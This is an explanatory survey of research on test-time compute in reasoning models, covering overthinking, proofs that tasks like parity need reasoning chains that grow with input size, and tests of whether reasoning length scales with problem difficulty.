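# Test-time compute and problem difficulty: theory and the evidence on overthinking in reasoning models

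## What the question asks: compute, difficulty and overthinking

Test-time compute is the computation a language model uses to answer a question after it has been trained. Much of it now goes into reasoning. Models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 write long intermediate text before they answer, and their accuracy on hard mathematics and programming problems tends to rise with the length of that text. But longer text is slower and more expensive to produce, and past some point it may not improve accuracy or may even reduce it. Researchers therefore ask how much reasoning a problem needs, whether that amount grows with the problem's difficulty, and whether current models write too much, especially on trivial questions. Some of their disagreements arise because they define "difficulty" and the right "amount" of reasoning differently.

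### Tokens, chains of thought and reasoning models

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It writes one token at a time, and each token takes another run through the network, so the number of tokens is a fair measure of compute for any one model. A chain of thought is text in which the model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Users can get an ordinary model to write one with an instruction such as "think step by step", while a reasoning model is trained to write one unprompted. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training method. The model first imitates worked examples, then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems with checkable answers and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones.

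*Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025) divides a reasoning model's output into a sequence of reasoning steps and a final answer. The tokens before the final answer are its reasoning tokens. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, *Reasoning models*, programs that call the model cannot see these tokens, but the tokens take up room in its context window (the text it can hold at once) and OpenAI charges for them. For example, 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer are billed as about 3,300 output tokens, according to an entry on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*. Customers have some control over the number of reasoning tokens. OpenAI offers a reasoning effort setting on its current models, and Anthropic has a similar one that trades thoroughness against tokens. Plain instructions work less well.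 In Anthropic's own tests, reported in *Steering thinking*, asking Claude Fable 5.2 to answer without deliberating did not stop it from reasoning at medium effort and above.

Extra compute can be sequential, lengthening a single chain of reasoning as the model continues, checks its work and revises. It can also be parallel, producing several independent attempts at the same question, from which one answer must be chosen. A majority vote picks the most common answer, while a verifier (a program or a second model) scores the candidates for correctness. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verifiers that learn only from whether final answers were right from verifiers that learn to judge every step, which are more precise but need more human labelling.

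Suppose a model gets a question right in 40% of its attempts. Five independent attempts will include at least one correct answer about 92% of the time, and a perfect verifier would find it. A vote over many attempts works well if the wrong answers are spread over many values, but if half of all attempts give the same wrong answer, more votes make that answer more likely to win. Most work on overthinking concerns a single chain of reasoning, and "length" there means the length of that chain, usually in tokens.

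### Three different amounts

Someone who asks how much reasoning a problem needs may want to know the fewest tokens a model can use to solve it, the length at which accuracy peaks, or the amount worth paying for.

Researchers can prove or measure the fewest reasoning tokens a question needs. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) shows, for an abstract model of a language model, that finding the majority symbol in a string takes a number of reasoning tokens that grows at least in proportion to the string's length. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) gave several models the same mathematics questions under 31 different instructions, such as "only use bullet points" or a word limit. On one sample question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right under nearly every instruction that led it to write more than about 53 tokens, and wrong when it wrote fewer. They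 call this threshold the question's token complexity, τ, and propose that one exists for each model and question, with the answer correct exactly when the chain of thought has at least τ tokens.

The best-fitting thresholds classified roughly 90% to 97% of the outcomes correctly. Some of that accuracy was guaranteed, because Lee and colleagues chose each threshold after seeing the results, and a question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong fits some threshold perfectly.

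A threshold rule also assumes that the answer stays right once the chain is longer than τ, so it can't describe a chain that goes wrong by continuing too long. Optimal length is a separate quantity, the length at which a given model is most accurate on a given problem, regardless of how much compute it uses. Hu and colleagues describe a repeated finding that accuracy rises with length to a peak and then declines. If that holds, the optimal length is finite.

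The amount of compute worth buying also depends on the value of a correct answer and the price of tokens. The marginal gain is the increase in the chance of a correct answer from one more unit of compute. More reasoning is worth buying as long as the marginal gain, multiplied by the value of a correct answer, exceeds the price of that unit. The figures below are invented for one model on one problem, where a correct answer is worth 10 cents and a thousand tokens cost 2.5 cents.

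| Tokens in the chain | Correct attempts | Expected value (cents) | Cost (cents) | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0.0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 200 | 30% | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 400 | 70% | 7.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 800 | 78% | 7.8 | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| 1,600 | 80% | 8.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3,200 | 74% | 7.4 | 8.0 | −0.6 |

In the table, the shortest chain that ever produces a correct answer has 200 tokens, the chain with the highest net value has 400, and accuracy peaks at 1,600. If "solve" means being right at least half the time, the minimum rises to 400. If a correct answer were worth two dollars, the chain with the highest net value would have 1,600 tokens, but no value would justify 3,200, because accuracy has already peaked. The first row shows no gain from 100 tokens, so someone who stopped there for lack of progress would miss the steep rise in accuracy that follows.

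Real curves can be just as flat near the top. On a set of university-level mathematics questions, Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 42% when it gave only the answer, in about 10 tokens. It scored 79% with an average of 189 tokens, 80% with 415 and 81% with 586. The last two points of accuracy took about three times as many tokens. Whether 586 tokens is too many depends on how much those two points are worth.

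A claim that reasoning should grow with difficulty can therefore be true for one of these amounts and false for another. For example, a problem may provably require a large minimum amount of reasoning, but a model may be so unlikely to solve it at any practical length that the amount worth using is zero.

### What makes a problem hard

The most common measure of difficulty is the failure rate, or how often a given model gets the question wrong in one attempt. In *Too long; didn't solve*, Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026) had five models try each of 607 new mathematics problems five times and calculated the share of attempts that failed. This share depends on the model as well as the problem, and on the same set GPT-5 failed 42% of the time while GPT-4.1 failed 86%. One way to reduce this dependence is to pool results from many models. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty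 Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) took the results of thousands of models from a public leaderboard and fitted a formula from educational testing, in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−β)). A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty is therefore right half the time.

Other measures of difficulty don't use a model's results. One is a level assigned by people, such as a school grade or an expert's rating, though Cabrera and colleagues call grade labels largely subjective because education systems differ. Another is input size, such as the number of digits in a multiplication or connections in a network. A third is the smallest number of elementary steps needed to solve the problem. *Ladders of Thought* (2026) uses a measure of this kind, so a problem with three arithmetic operations has difficulty 3. It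 uses this rather than the length of a model's reasoning chain because padding inflates length. The number of steps depends on how a step is defined, and in that paper a language model estimates the number.

These measures agree poorly. Kordi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the number of steps and their pooled difficulty on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Cabrera and colleagues found that failure rose with the length of the problem statement (correlation 0.28) and of the human-written solution (0.32). However, they had discarded or revised any problem that two strong models could solve, and removing easy problems may weaken a correlation.

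Adding up a long list of small numbers is primary-school work, so it is easy by some measures of difficulty, but it is hard by others because it has a large input and many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that paired words with integers and named one word per turn. The model had to keep a running total without writing any reasoning. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and no error is ever repaired, then t steps all succeed with probability p^t, so a model with 99% accuracy per step has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. The real models did worse than this formula predicts, because their accuracy per step fell as their earlier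 errors accumulated in their context. Reasoning helped greatly. When the model had to do many additions in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 without a chain of thought failed at four steps, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed more than 100.

A model may fail to recall a minor composer's birthplace as often as it fails the sum, even though the question is short and there is nothing to work out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on a thousand factual questions, about 90% of which need only a single fact. With reasoning off, it got 20.6% right. Reasoning raised the score, but some of the gain did not depend on the content of the reasoning. When they replaced the chain with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length, the model still got 26.2% right. The benefit of this filler grew up to about 2,000 tokens and then shrank. *Test-Time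 Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that on the same questions more reasoning did not consistently raise accuracy for most models, and sometimes led to more invented answers. Some reasoning may therefore help with factual questions even if adding more does not. A long chain helps far more with the sum than with the fact, even when a model fails both equally often.

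*Performative Thinking?* (2025) argues against measuring a problem's difficulty by the length of the chain of thought a model writes. In its maze experiments, length tracked the complexity of the maze only when the test mazes resembled those in training. Measuring difficulty by tokens also makes it circular to conclude that harder problems take more tokens. Token complexity, which Lee and colleagues also offer as a measure of difficulty, has the same problem, so it cannot serve as independent evidence that harder problems require a higher minimum number of tokens.

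### Overthinking and underthinking

Overthinking covers two faults. Wasteful overthinking is reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer, without making it worse. Yue and colleagues give the example of a twenty-step chain for a problem that needs three steps, and researchers first measured overthinking by counting the tokens models used on sums as simple as 2 + 3. Harmful overthinking is further reasoning that turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Shortening the chain is an obvious remedy for wasteful overthinking, which uses up money and time, but it may not fix harmful overthinking, which makes the model less reliable.

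Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, test both notions. They cut a finished chain at every line break, force the model to answer from each partial chain, and note the first point at which the answer is correct. They count everything after that point as overthinking, which is wasteful (they say "verbose") if the final answer is still correct and harmful if it is not. By this test, Qwen3 reached a correct answer and then lost it on a third of the problems from AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics competition. But the test can count a correct answer that the model had no grounds for, because a chain may have hundreds of cut points and a model that wavers between two candidates will pass through the right one. Caldarella and colleagues reply that pure luck should show most on multiple-choice questions, whereas they found more harmful overthinking on questions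 with free answers. This is evidence against blind guessing, but weaker evidence against wavering. Their "optimal length", the length of the chain at the first correct answer, also differs from the peak of an accuracy curve, since nobody could stop there without knowing the answer in advance.

Average accuracy can rise even when longer reasoning makes some individual chains go wrong. In the invented table, accuracy rises from 78% to 80% between 800 and 1,600 tokens. This could happen because two attempts in a hundred changed from wrong to right, or because ten did while eight changed from right to wrong.

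Underthinking is stopping or dropping promising lines of thought too soon on a problem that needed more work. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) reports it in two small models. Their chains grew longer as easy questions got somewhat harder, but did not reliably do so on questions that were too hard for the models. A short chain on such a question is a fault only if a longer one would have solved it. The judgment can also depend on the goal. For the model in the table, 800 tokens is too many for a buyer who values the answer at 10 cents, but too few for one who wants the highest accuracy.

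### Across questions and within one question

Researchers compare length with correctness in two ways. In an across-question comparison, they pool the answers to many questions and check whether the longer ones are more often wrong, which they usually are. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) finds this pattern over six mathematics benchmarks, most clearly beyond 10,000 tokens. Su and colleagues tested models on MATH, and one model's wrong answers averaged about 6,100 tokens, compared with about 2,500 for its right ones. They capped answers at roughly 8,000 tokens, so some answers may have been wrong only because they were cut off.

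A within-question comparison takes several answers by one model to the same question and compares the longer ones with the shorter ones. It can give the opposite result to a comparison that pools answers across questions. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 88% of the time when it uses 400 tokens and 92% when it uses 600, and a hard question correctly 25% of the time when it uses 4,000 tokens and 35% when it uses 6,000. Longer chains do better on each question, but they look far worse in the pooled data because the hard question produces the longest chains and most of the errors.

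Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, remove this effect by collecting 16 chains per question and subtracting the question's average length and correctness from each chain's values before correlating the two. For most of their ten models, shorter chains were still correct more often. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) instead rescales chain lengths to run from 0 to 1 for each problem, and finds that accuracy rises with length, peaks and then falls. The two results are compatible because a correlation yields a single slope, which is negative when most of a model's chains are longer than the peak length.

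Comparing chains of different lengths on the same question controls for difficulty, but it does not show whether length causes errors or results from them. It also cannot show whether a model uses more tokens on harder problems. Testing that requires comparing different questions, using a measure of difficulty that is not based on token counts.

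## Proofs that larger problems need more reasoning tokens

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers. In each layer, units called attention heads collect information from earlier positions in the text, which the layer then processes. A longer input gives each layer more positions to process in parallel but doesn't add layers, so the number of operations the model can do in sequence before producing the next token stays the same. Each token the model writes and reads back gives it another pass through the whole stack, so a chain of thought allows more operations in sequence. For some problems, theorists can prove that the chain has to grow with the input.

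The standard example is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. A model can solve it by writing down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on. For the string 10110100, this chain is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, with 1 for odd and 0 for even, so the string has an even number of 1s. Each step is easy because it depends only on the previous entry and one new bit, but a string of a thousand bits takes a thousand steps.

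Upper bounds, which show that a chain of some length is enough, are fairly easy to prove. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) constructs transformers that simulate Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, using a chain whose length is roughly proportional to the machine's running time. Lower bounds are harder to prove because they have to rule out every shorter chain, including ones nobody has thought of.

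### Parity when each head reads one position

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on the number of reasoning tokens needed for parity in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*. They assume "hard" attention, in which each head reads only the position with the highest score, while a head in a real model takes a weighted average over many positions. The numbers of layers and heads must stay fixed as the input grows, but almost everything else may vary, and there can even be a different network for each input length.

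The proof has to show that parity has no shortcut that avoids reading every bit. Some problems do have one, even though every bit matters to the answer. For example, a single head reads only one bit, but it can check whether all the bits are 1 without a chain by looking for a 0. Suppose a chain of M tokens solves parity for strings of N bits, and that M grows more slowly than N.

1. Fix a small share of the input bits, say 10%, so that every value the network computes at an input position depends on at most c of the remaining bits. A lemma that Michael Hahn published in 2020 guarantees that this is possible, with a c that doesn't depend on N.
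2. Take one of the heads that help to produce the first token of the chain. Find the highest score that any position could give it under any setting of the free bits, and fix the c or fewer bits that produce this score. The head now reads that position, whatever the other bits are.
3. Do the same for every head in every layer. With H heads in each of L layers, this fixes at most c × H × L more bits, and the first token can no longer change.
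4. Repeat this for the rest of the chain, which includes the answer. In total this fixes at most c × H × L × M bits beyond the original 10%.
5. Since M grows more slowly than N, some bits are still free once the string is long enough. Flipping one of them changes the parity but not the model's answer, so the model is wrong on some strings.

M must therefore grow at least in proportion to N, and no chain can be shorter than the full list of running parities by more than a constant factor. A constant factor can still save many tokens. Amiri and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of up to 500 bits, and the models still succeeded when the chain contained only every second or third running parity.

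The proof also gives no usable token count. With two heads per layer, its formula for c yields at least 5 after one layer, 325 after two, and more than 10^100 after three. For a three-layer network, the guaranteed minimum is therefore less than one token for any string that could physically exist. The theorem only describes how the minimum grows in the limit, so evidence about practical sizes has to come from experiments.

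Amiri and colleagues use the same method on three other problems:

- **Multiplication.** The middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers needs a chain at least proportional to N. Long multiplication takes about N² steps, but a faster method brings the chain down to about N log N. With that chain, small trained transformers multiplied numbers of up to 16 binary digits with at least 99.8% accuracy.
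- **Median.** Finding the middle value of N numbers also needs a chain at least proportional to N, and listing the lower half in order is enough.
- **Reachability.** Deciding whether a path joins two points in a network needs a chain at least proportional to the written length of the list of connections. A systematic search achieves this.

Filler doesn't help much with parity. A chain that repeats one meaningless token would have to grow faster than any power of N to solve it, because filler gives the network more positions but no new intermediate results. This is compatible with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that filler helps on factual questions, which need few operations in sequence.

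Amiri and colleagues also gave parity problems of 10 to 70 bits to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini. When the models answered correctly, the length of their reasoning chains grew at least linearly with the number of bits. This fits the theorem, but it would also happen if the models wrote more than they needed. On multiplication, DeepSeek-R1 did write more than it needed, using the N² method although a shorter one exists.

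### Faster than linear growth

All of these bounds are linear or nearly linear. A proof that some familiar problem needs, say, N² tokens would be a breakthrough in computer science. A transformer with a chain of thought can simulate a Turing machine step by step, so the proof would also show that no Turing machine solves the problem in fewer than about N² steps, and such results are extremely rare.

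Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that for some problems the number of tokens needed grows faster than the input length n. For any reasonable chain length r(n) that is at least n, and any ε > 0, some problems can be solved with about r(n)^(1+ε) tokens but not with any constant multiple of r(n). For example, some problems can be solved with n^1.01 tokens but not with n.

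Known conversions between transformers and Turing machines imply that some problems can be solved with r(n)^9 reasoning tokens but not with r(n). Le and colleagues narrow this gap to r(n) versus r(n)^(1+ε) by padding inputs with blank symbols. If raising the budget from r(n) to r(n)^(1+ε) added no solvable problems, padding would show that raising it to r(n)^(1+2ε) adds none either, then r(n)^(1+4ε), and so on past r(n)^9, which contradicts the first result. The argument doesn't identify any natural problem that needs the extra tokens, and it doesn't cover reasoning chains shorter than the input.

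### Limits on moving information

*Reasoning about Reasoning* uses a different simplified model of transformers, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), which limits how much information can reach the next token. Wherever the text is split into an earlier and a later part, the computation on the later part can use only an a-bit summary of the earlier part, made without knowledge of what follows, and b individual tokens that it looks up there. The values of a and b stay the same as the input grows.

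Parity needs no chain in this model because a one-bit summary can carry the parity of the earlier part. Majority, the question of whether a string has more 1s than 0s, is harder because a fixed number of bits can't hold a growing count. *Reasoning about Reasoning* proves linear minimums for majority, reachability, and a triplet problem, which asks whether any two numbers in a list, added to the last one, give a multiple of a given number.

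The proof constructs two inputs that have opposite answers but that the model cannot distinguish. A summary of *a* bits has only 2^*a* possible values, so among more than 2^*a* different beginnings, at least two have the same summary. The proof also gives both inputs the same tokens at every position the model looks up. Each token in the chain allows *b* more lookups, but if the chain grows more slowly than the input, there are always unread positions where the inputs can differ. The model then writes the same chain for both inputs and gets one of them wrong.

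Explicit constructions match the linear bound exactly for triplets, come within a logarithmic factor of it for majority, and match it for reachability only in densely connected networks. Pointer chasing, in which each entry in a list gives the next position to visit, needs no more tokens than there are links to follow, even if the list is much longer. The number of steps that depend on one another matters more than the size of the input, provided that a single pass can't shortcut those steps.

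The paper also tests GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on inputs of size 5 to 101, with 500 examples per size. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, it was almost always right, and its token count rose roughly linearly with input size. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the largest majority and triplet problems, but got only about 75% of large majority problems right.

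Linear growth in reasoning tokens fits the theory, but it would also appear if models habitually went through every item. DeepSeek-R1's chains grew in the same way on parity, which needs no chain under BAPO. Limiting the reasoning is a better test of whether a model needs it. *Reasoning about Reasoning* turned off GPT-5.2's built-in reasoning and asked the model to reason in its visible answer under a word limit. On triplets and reachability, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, while 200 words were enough for near-perfect scores at size 101. On majority, the model often refused to count item by item, so those results are little help in estimating the minimum reasoning needed.

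### Accuracy without the content of the chain

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) bound the accuracy of a transformer that loses what it wrote in its chain of thought. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any computation of fixed depth and reasonable size can reach. Running a transformer a fixed number of times is such a computation, so if the chain is replaced with filler, or anything else unrelated to its content, accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling, however the model was trained. They also prove that no fixed-depth computation can closely imitate the chains of a model that beats the ceiling, and that a single pass must be able to read the answer from a finished chain.

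For parity, the accuracy ceiling depends on numerical precision. If the network stores every number with a fixed number of digits, the ceiling approaches 50% as strings get longer, which is no better than guessing. If precision grows slowly with the input, the network can count, and the ceiling is 100%. But training may not produce that solution. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives an upper bound on the expected error of a transformer that learns parity. The bound grows exponentially with string length if the model answers in one pass, but only linearly if it writes a chain of thought.

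He and colleagues need a harder task for networks that can count. The model is given a list of rotations to apply to an object with 60 possible orientations, and must name the final orientation. The order of the rotations matters, so counting them isn't enough. On long lists, these networks can't beat the 1.7% accuracy of guessing, assuming a widely believed but unproved conjecture in complexity theory.

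Small transformers trained to write a chain of running results were right every time on lists of up to 128 rotations. When He and colleagues replaced the chain with filler or random tokens, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Networks trained without a chain could follow only about the first 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. A deeper model can therefore handle larger problems before it needs a chain.

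The theorems don't imply all of the failures. Combining two rotations takes a fixed amount of work, so a chain that records only every second result should be possible. Yet networks trained to write one stayed at chance. Results from the larger Qwen3 models, which received the task in words, raise a similar doubt. Qwen3-32B got 62% right on four rotations with its full chain, and no Qwen3 model exceeded 3% without one. But the models did just as badly without a chain on variants of the task with a ceiling of 100%. These models needed their chains, but the experiment doesn't show that every transformer would.

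He and colleagues also erased the chains of four reasoning models on competition mathematics, where nobody knows the ceiling. Accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. On MATH-500, a 500-problem mathematics benchmark, the models still solved 13% to 33% of the problems with no usable chain. The largest model solved the most, and it may not need even a short chain for the problems it solved.

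### Thresholds on single questions

The theorems concern families of problems whose size grows without limit, whereas token complexity, the threshold that Lee and colleagues fitted to each question, is measured for one model on one question. This threshold depends on the model as well as the question. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, it averaged about 18 tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 42 for the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, although their accuracy was similar (97% and 95%).

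Models usually write far more tokens than these thresholds. GPT-4o averaged 266 tokens on GSM8K when asked to think step by step, but Lee and colleagues estimate that an average of 24 would have been enough if it had used exactly the threshold number on each question. This would require knowing the thresholds in advance. GPT-4o did adjust its length somewhat. When it was told to ignore proper grammar on university-level mathematics, its token counts had a correlation of 0.54 with the thresholds.

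The lower bounds in *Reasoning about Reasoning* imply that a chain can be too short, but not that every chain above the threshold succeeds. They therefore support only half of the token complexity hypothesis, though the paper presents them as support for it.

### What the bounds leave open

The choice of idealised transformer can change the answer completely, as it does for parity:

| Assumption about the transformer | Chain needed for parity |
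|---|---|
| Each head reads one position | At least proportional to the string |
| Limited summaries and lookups (BAPO) | None |
| Fixed numerical precision | Must grow, at an unspecified rate |
| Precision that grows with input length | None in principle, though training may not find the solution |

Real models match none of these exactly. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether another kind of transformer could learn much shorter chains for their problems. A model that can run code can avoid a long chain by writing a short program to count the 1s.

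The bounds also concern the worst case, so many strings of a given length might need less reasoning than the hardest one. And they can't set a minimum number of tokens for any single question, such as 2 + 3 or a particular competition problem, because a large enough network could store the answer.

The proofs also don't cover problems that are hard for reasons other than size, such as recalling a composer's birthplace or finding a short proof that needs a rare idea. A high failure rate on such questions doesn't show how many reasoning tokens they need at minimum. The result that parity's minimum grows linearly with input length is therefore much weaker than the hypothesis that reasoning should grow in proportion to difficulty in general.

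A minimum number of reasoning tokens doesn't determine the optimal number. The theorems are compatible with accuracy that keeps rising above the minimum, levels off, or, as some theories propose, peaks and then declines.

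## The hypothesis that reasoning should grow in proportion to difficulty

The proofs of minimum length cover a few families of problems, such as parity and reachability. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) propose a much broader hypothesis in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*. It is that an optimal reasoning model uses compute in proportion to a question's complexity (the compute law), and that its accuracy falls exponentially as complexity rises (the accuracy law). Much of the paper tests how closely real models follow these laws.

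### The two laws

Zhang and colleagues define the complexity of a question x, written k(x) here, as the smallest number of primitive steps in any valid solution. A primitive step is one move of a fixed Turing machine, and a verifier decides which sequences of steps are valid solutions. C(x) is the average number of reasoning tokens the model writes on the question, and A(x) is its chance of answering correctly. The laws are:

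- **Compute law:** C(x) = a·k(x) + o(k(x))
- **Accuracy law:** A(x) = exp(−b·k(x))

The constants a and b depend on the model and on how it samples tokens. The term o(k(x)) is overhead, such as introductory phrases, that becomes negligible relative to k(x) as questions get more complex. If a is 20 and the overhead is negligible, a question of 50 steps gets 1,000 tokens and a question of 100 steps gets 2,000. The accuracy law is the formula p^t for t independent steps, with b = −ln p. Real models were less accurate than this formula predicts on Sinha and colleagues' long sums.

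A model can obey the compute law and still overthink wastefully. The law puts no limit on a, so a model that writes 1,000 tokens per step obeys it as well as one that writes ten. The law also allows any fixed overhead. A model that added 2,000 useless tokens to every answer would still obey it in the limit, although nearly all its reasoning on 2 + 3 would be waste. Zhang and colleagues expect this overhead to be very small in practice.

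Another difficulty is that k(x) counts the steps in a solution, which may be far fewer than the steps needed to find it. If the question is to factor 8,051, a solution that starts from the right factors needs only one multiplication, 83 × 97, but a model that doesn't know them has to try many candidates. Whether k(x) includes this search depends on what the verifier accepts, and Zhang and colleagues leave that open.

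### Two properties that stand in for complexity

Nobody can calculate k(x) for most questions, because that would mean ruling out every shorter solution. Zhang and colleagues therefore test two properties that don't require its value. Monotonicity means that a model never uses fewer tokens on a more complex question than on a simpler one, and never answers it more accurately. Additivity, which they call compositionality, means that two independent questions joined in one prompt should take as many tokens as they take in total when asked separately. Two questions are independent if the complexity of the joined question is the sum of their complexities.

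Accuracies on separate questions should multiply. If a model gets one question right 80% of the time and another 70% of the time, it should get both right 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the time. The accuracy law gives the same result. With b = 0.01, these accuracies correspond to about 22 and 36 steps, and the accuracy over the combined 58 steps is exp(−0.01 × 58), or 0.56.

Together, the two properties imply the compute law:

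1. If two questions are equally complex, monotonicity applies in both directions, so they get the same number of tokens. Compute therefore depends only on complexity, and we can write it as f(k).
2. Joining m independent questions of complexity u gives a question of complexity m·u. By additivity, f(m·u) = m·f(u).
3. Three questions of complexity 2 and two questions of complexity 3 both add up to complexity 6. So 3·f(2) = 2·f(3), which means that f(2)/2 = f(3)/3. The same argument works for any two levels of complexity, so tokens per step are constant.

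The accuracy law follows in the same way, using the logarithm of accuracy. Both proofs assume an unlimited supply of independent questions at every level of complexity. In practice, Zhang and colleagues treat questions as independent if they share no mathematical concepts, so the supply would run out if the list of concepts were finite. The proof of the compute law also allows a = 0, since a model that never reasons satisfies both compute properties.

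### Longer versions of the same question

To test monotonicity, Zhang and colleagues built the LoRe-Mono benchmark from 40 seed questions, ten each in mathematics, science, language and code. Each seed question has 30 variants, and variant N repeats the same operation N times. In one, the model must find a matrix after N updates, and in another, the output of a short program whose loop runs N times. They removed questions whose answers repeated in a cycle, because a model could guess those answers without carrying out all the operations. Ten open models answered every variant eight times.

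The rank correlation between N and the number of reasoning tokens, which is 1 if tokens rise with every increase in N, was between 0.967 and 0.995 for nine models. The lowest correlation, 0.875, was for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's outputs). The rank correlation between N and the logarithm of accuracy ranged from −0.87 to −0.98, so accuracy fell as the variants got longer.

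A rank correlation can't test proportionality. It would be 1 for a model that wrote 100 tokens per operation, for one that wrote 5,000 tokens plus one more per operation, and for one whose token count grew with the square of N.

Averaging also raised the scores. Zhang and colleagues calculated the overall correlation after rescaling each question's token counts and averaging them over all 40 questions, which smooths out irregularities in single questions. The 1.5B model's correlation was 0.875 overall, but −0.35 in language and 0.15 in code, where it sometimes wrote no reasoning at all. Sky-T1-32B, a much larger model, scored 0.97 overall and 0.71 in language.

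N doesn't always track the length of the shortest solution, either. In one science question, a simulated reactor turns one unit of raw material into product in each time step if a unit of a helper molecule is available, and it regains one unit of the helper at fixed intervals. The amount of product after N time steps is the smallest of N, the initial raw material, and the helper units supplied before the last time step. A model that notices this needs hardly more work for 30 time steps than for one.

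LoRe-Mono is still good evidence that these models write more when the same kind of work gets longer. It compares each variant only with other variants of the same seed question, so it can't show whether the models rank different kinds of questions correctly.

### The squaring question

The paper's best-known result contradicts this hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 a summation question, a squaring question, and a combination of the two ("sum, then square"). R1 wrote about 300 more reasoning tokens on the squaring question than on the combination, and its accuracy on the squaring question was 12.5% lower. If they sampled eight answers to each question, as in their benchmark tests, that difference in accuracy could be due to a single wrong answer.

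The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* generalizes in its headline from this example to reasoning models as a whole. The paper found mostly the reverse, as the article reports further down. Across LoRe-Mono as a whole, all ten models tended to write more on the more complex variants, with the clear exception of the 1.5B model on language questions. The article also says the lower accuracy was on the combined question, but it was on the simpler squaring question.

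### Two questions in one prompt

Real models departed much further from additivity. For a benchmark called LoRe-Compo, Zhang and colleagues joined 250 pairs of questions from MATH-500 and told the models to answer each pair in order. For each pair, they took the absolute difference between the tokens used on the joined question and the total for the two questions asked separately. They then divided the sum of these differences by the sum of the separate totals. For example, if two questions take 2,000 and 3,000 tokens separately but 3,350 together, the deviation for that pair is 0.33. The ten models scored between 0.32 and 0.53. Two models trained specifically to control the length of their reasoning still scored 0.33 and 0.34.

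Some of this deviation is noise. Each token count averages only eight chains, so even a perfectly additive model would score above zero. If the standard deviation of chain length were half the mean, noise alone would produce a deviation of about 0.17 for two equally long questions. All ten models scored well above that.

Zhang and colleagues treated questions as independent if MATH-500 listed them under different subjects. This criterion is loose, since one of their pairs combines a question about walking across a rectangular field with an equation containing a square root, and both involve squares and roots. But two questions can use the same concept without sharing any calculation, so the subject labels probably had little effect on the totals.

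The score doesn't show whether joined questions got too many tokens or too few. In one example, the 1.5B model averaged 2,177 and 3,547 tokens on two questions that it always answered correctly. It averaged only 732 tokens on the joined question and answered it correctly in a quarter of its attempts.

A larger experiment suggests that such shortfalls are typical. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) joined 3 to 20 questions in a prompt and labelled each one to identify its part of the reasoning. With q questions in a prompt, the tokens per question fell to roughly q^−0.54 of the usual number (the median over models and datasets), so each of ten questions got about 29%. Long and short chains shrank by about the same factor. Extrapolated to a pair, this gives a total 31% below the sum for the two questions asked separately, close to the smallest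 deviations on LoRe-Compo. The newer Qwen3.8 27B was much closer to additivity, with a median exponent of −0.15, which gives a shortfall of about 10% for a pair.

Accuracies didn't multiply either. If they did, a model would be as accurate on each question when it shared a prompt with others as when it was asked alone. Li and colleagues chose questions that a model had solved in three out of three attempts, then measured its accuracy on each one alone in fresh runs. When ten of these questions shared a prompt, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The losses were generally largest on questions that took long chains of reasoning when asked alone.

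A departure from additivity isn't always a fault, however. On StrategyQA, whose questions need little reasoning, putting six questions in one prompt cut tokens by 68% on average and raised accuracy by 2.4 points. On GPQA-Diamond, whose questions are harder, the same change cut tokens by 61% and lowered accuracy by 10.5 points. Additive compute would have prevented the loss of accuracy on GPQA-Diamond but kept the unnecessary tokens on StrategyQA.

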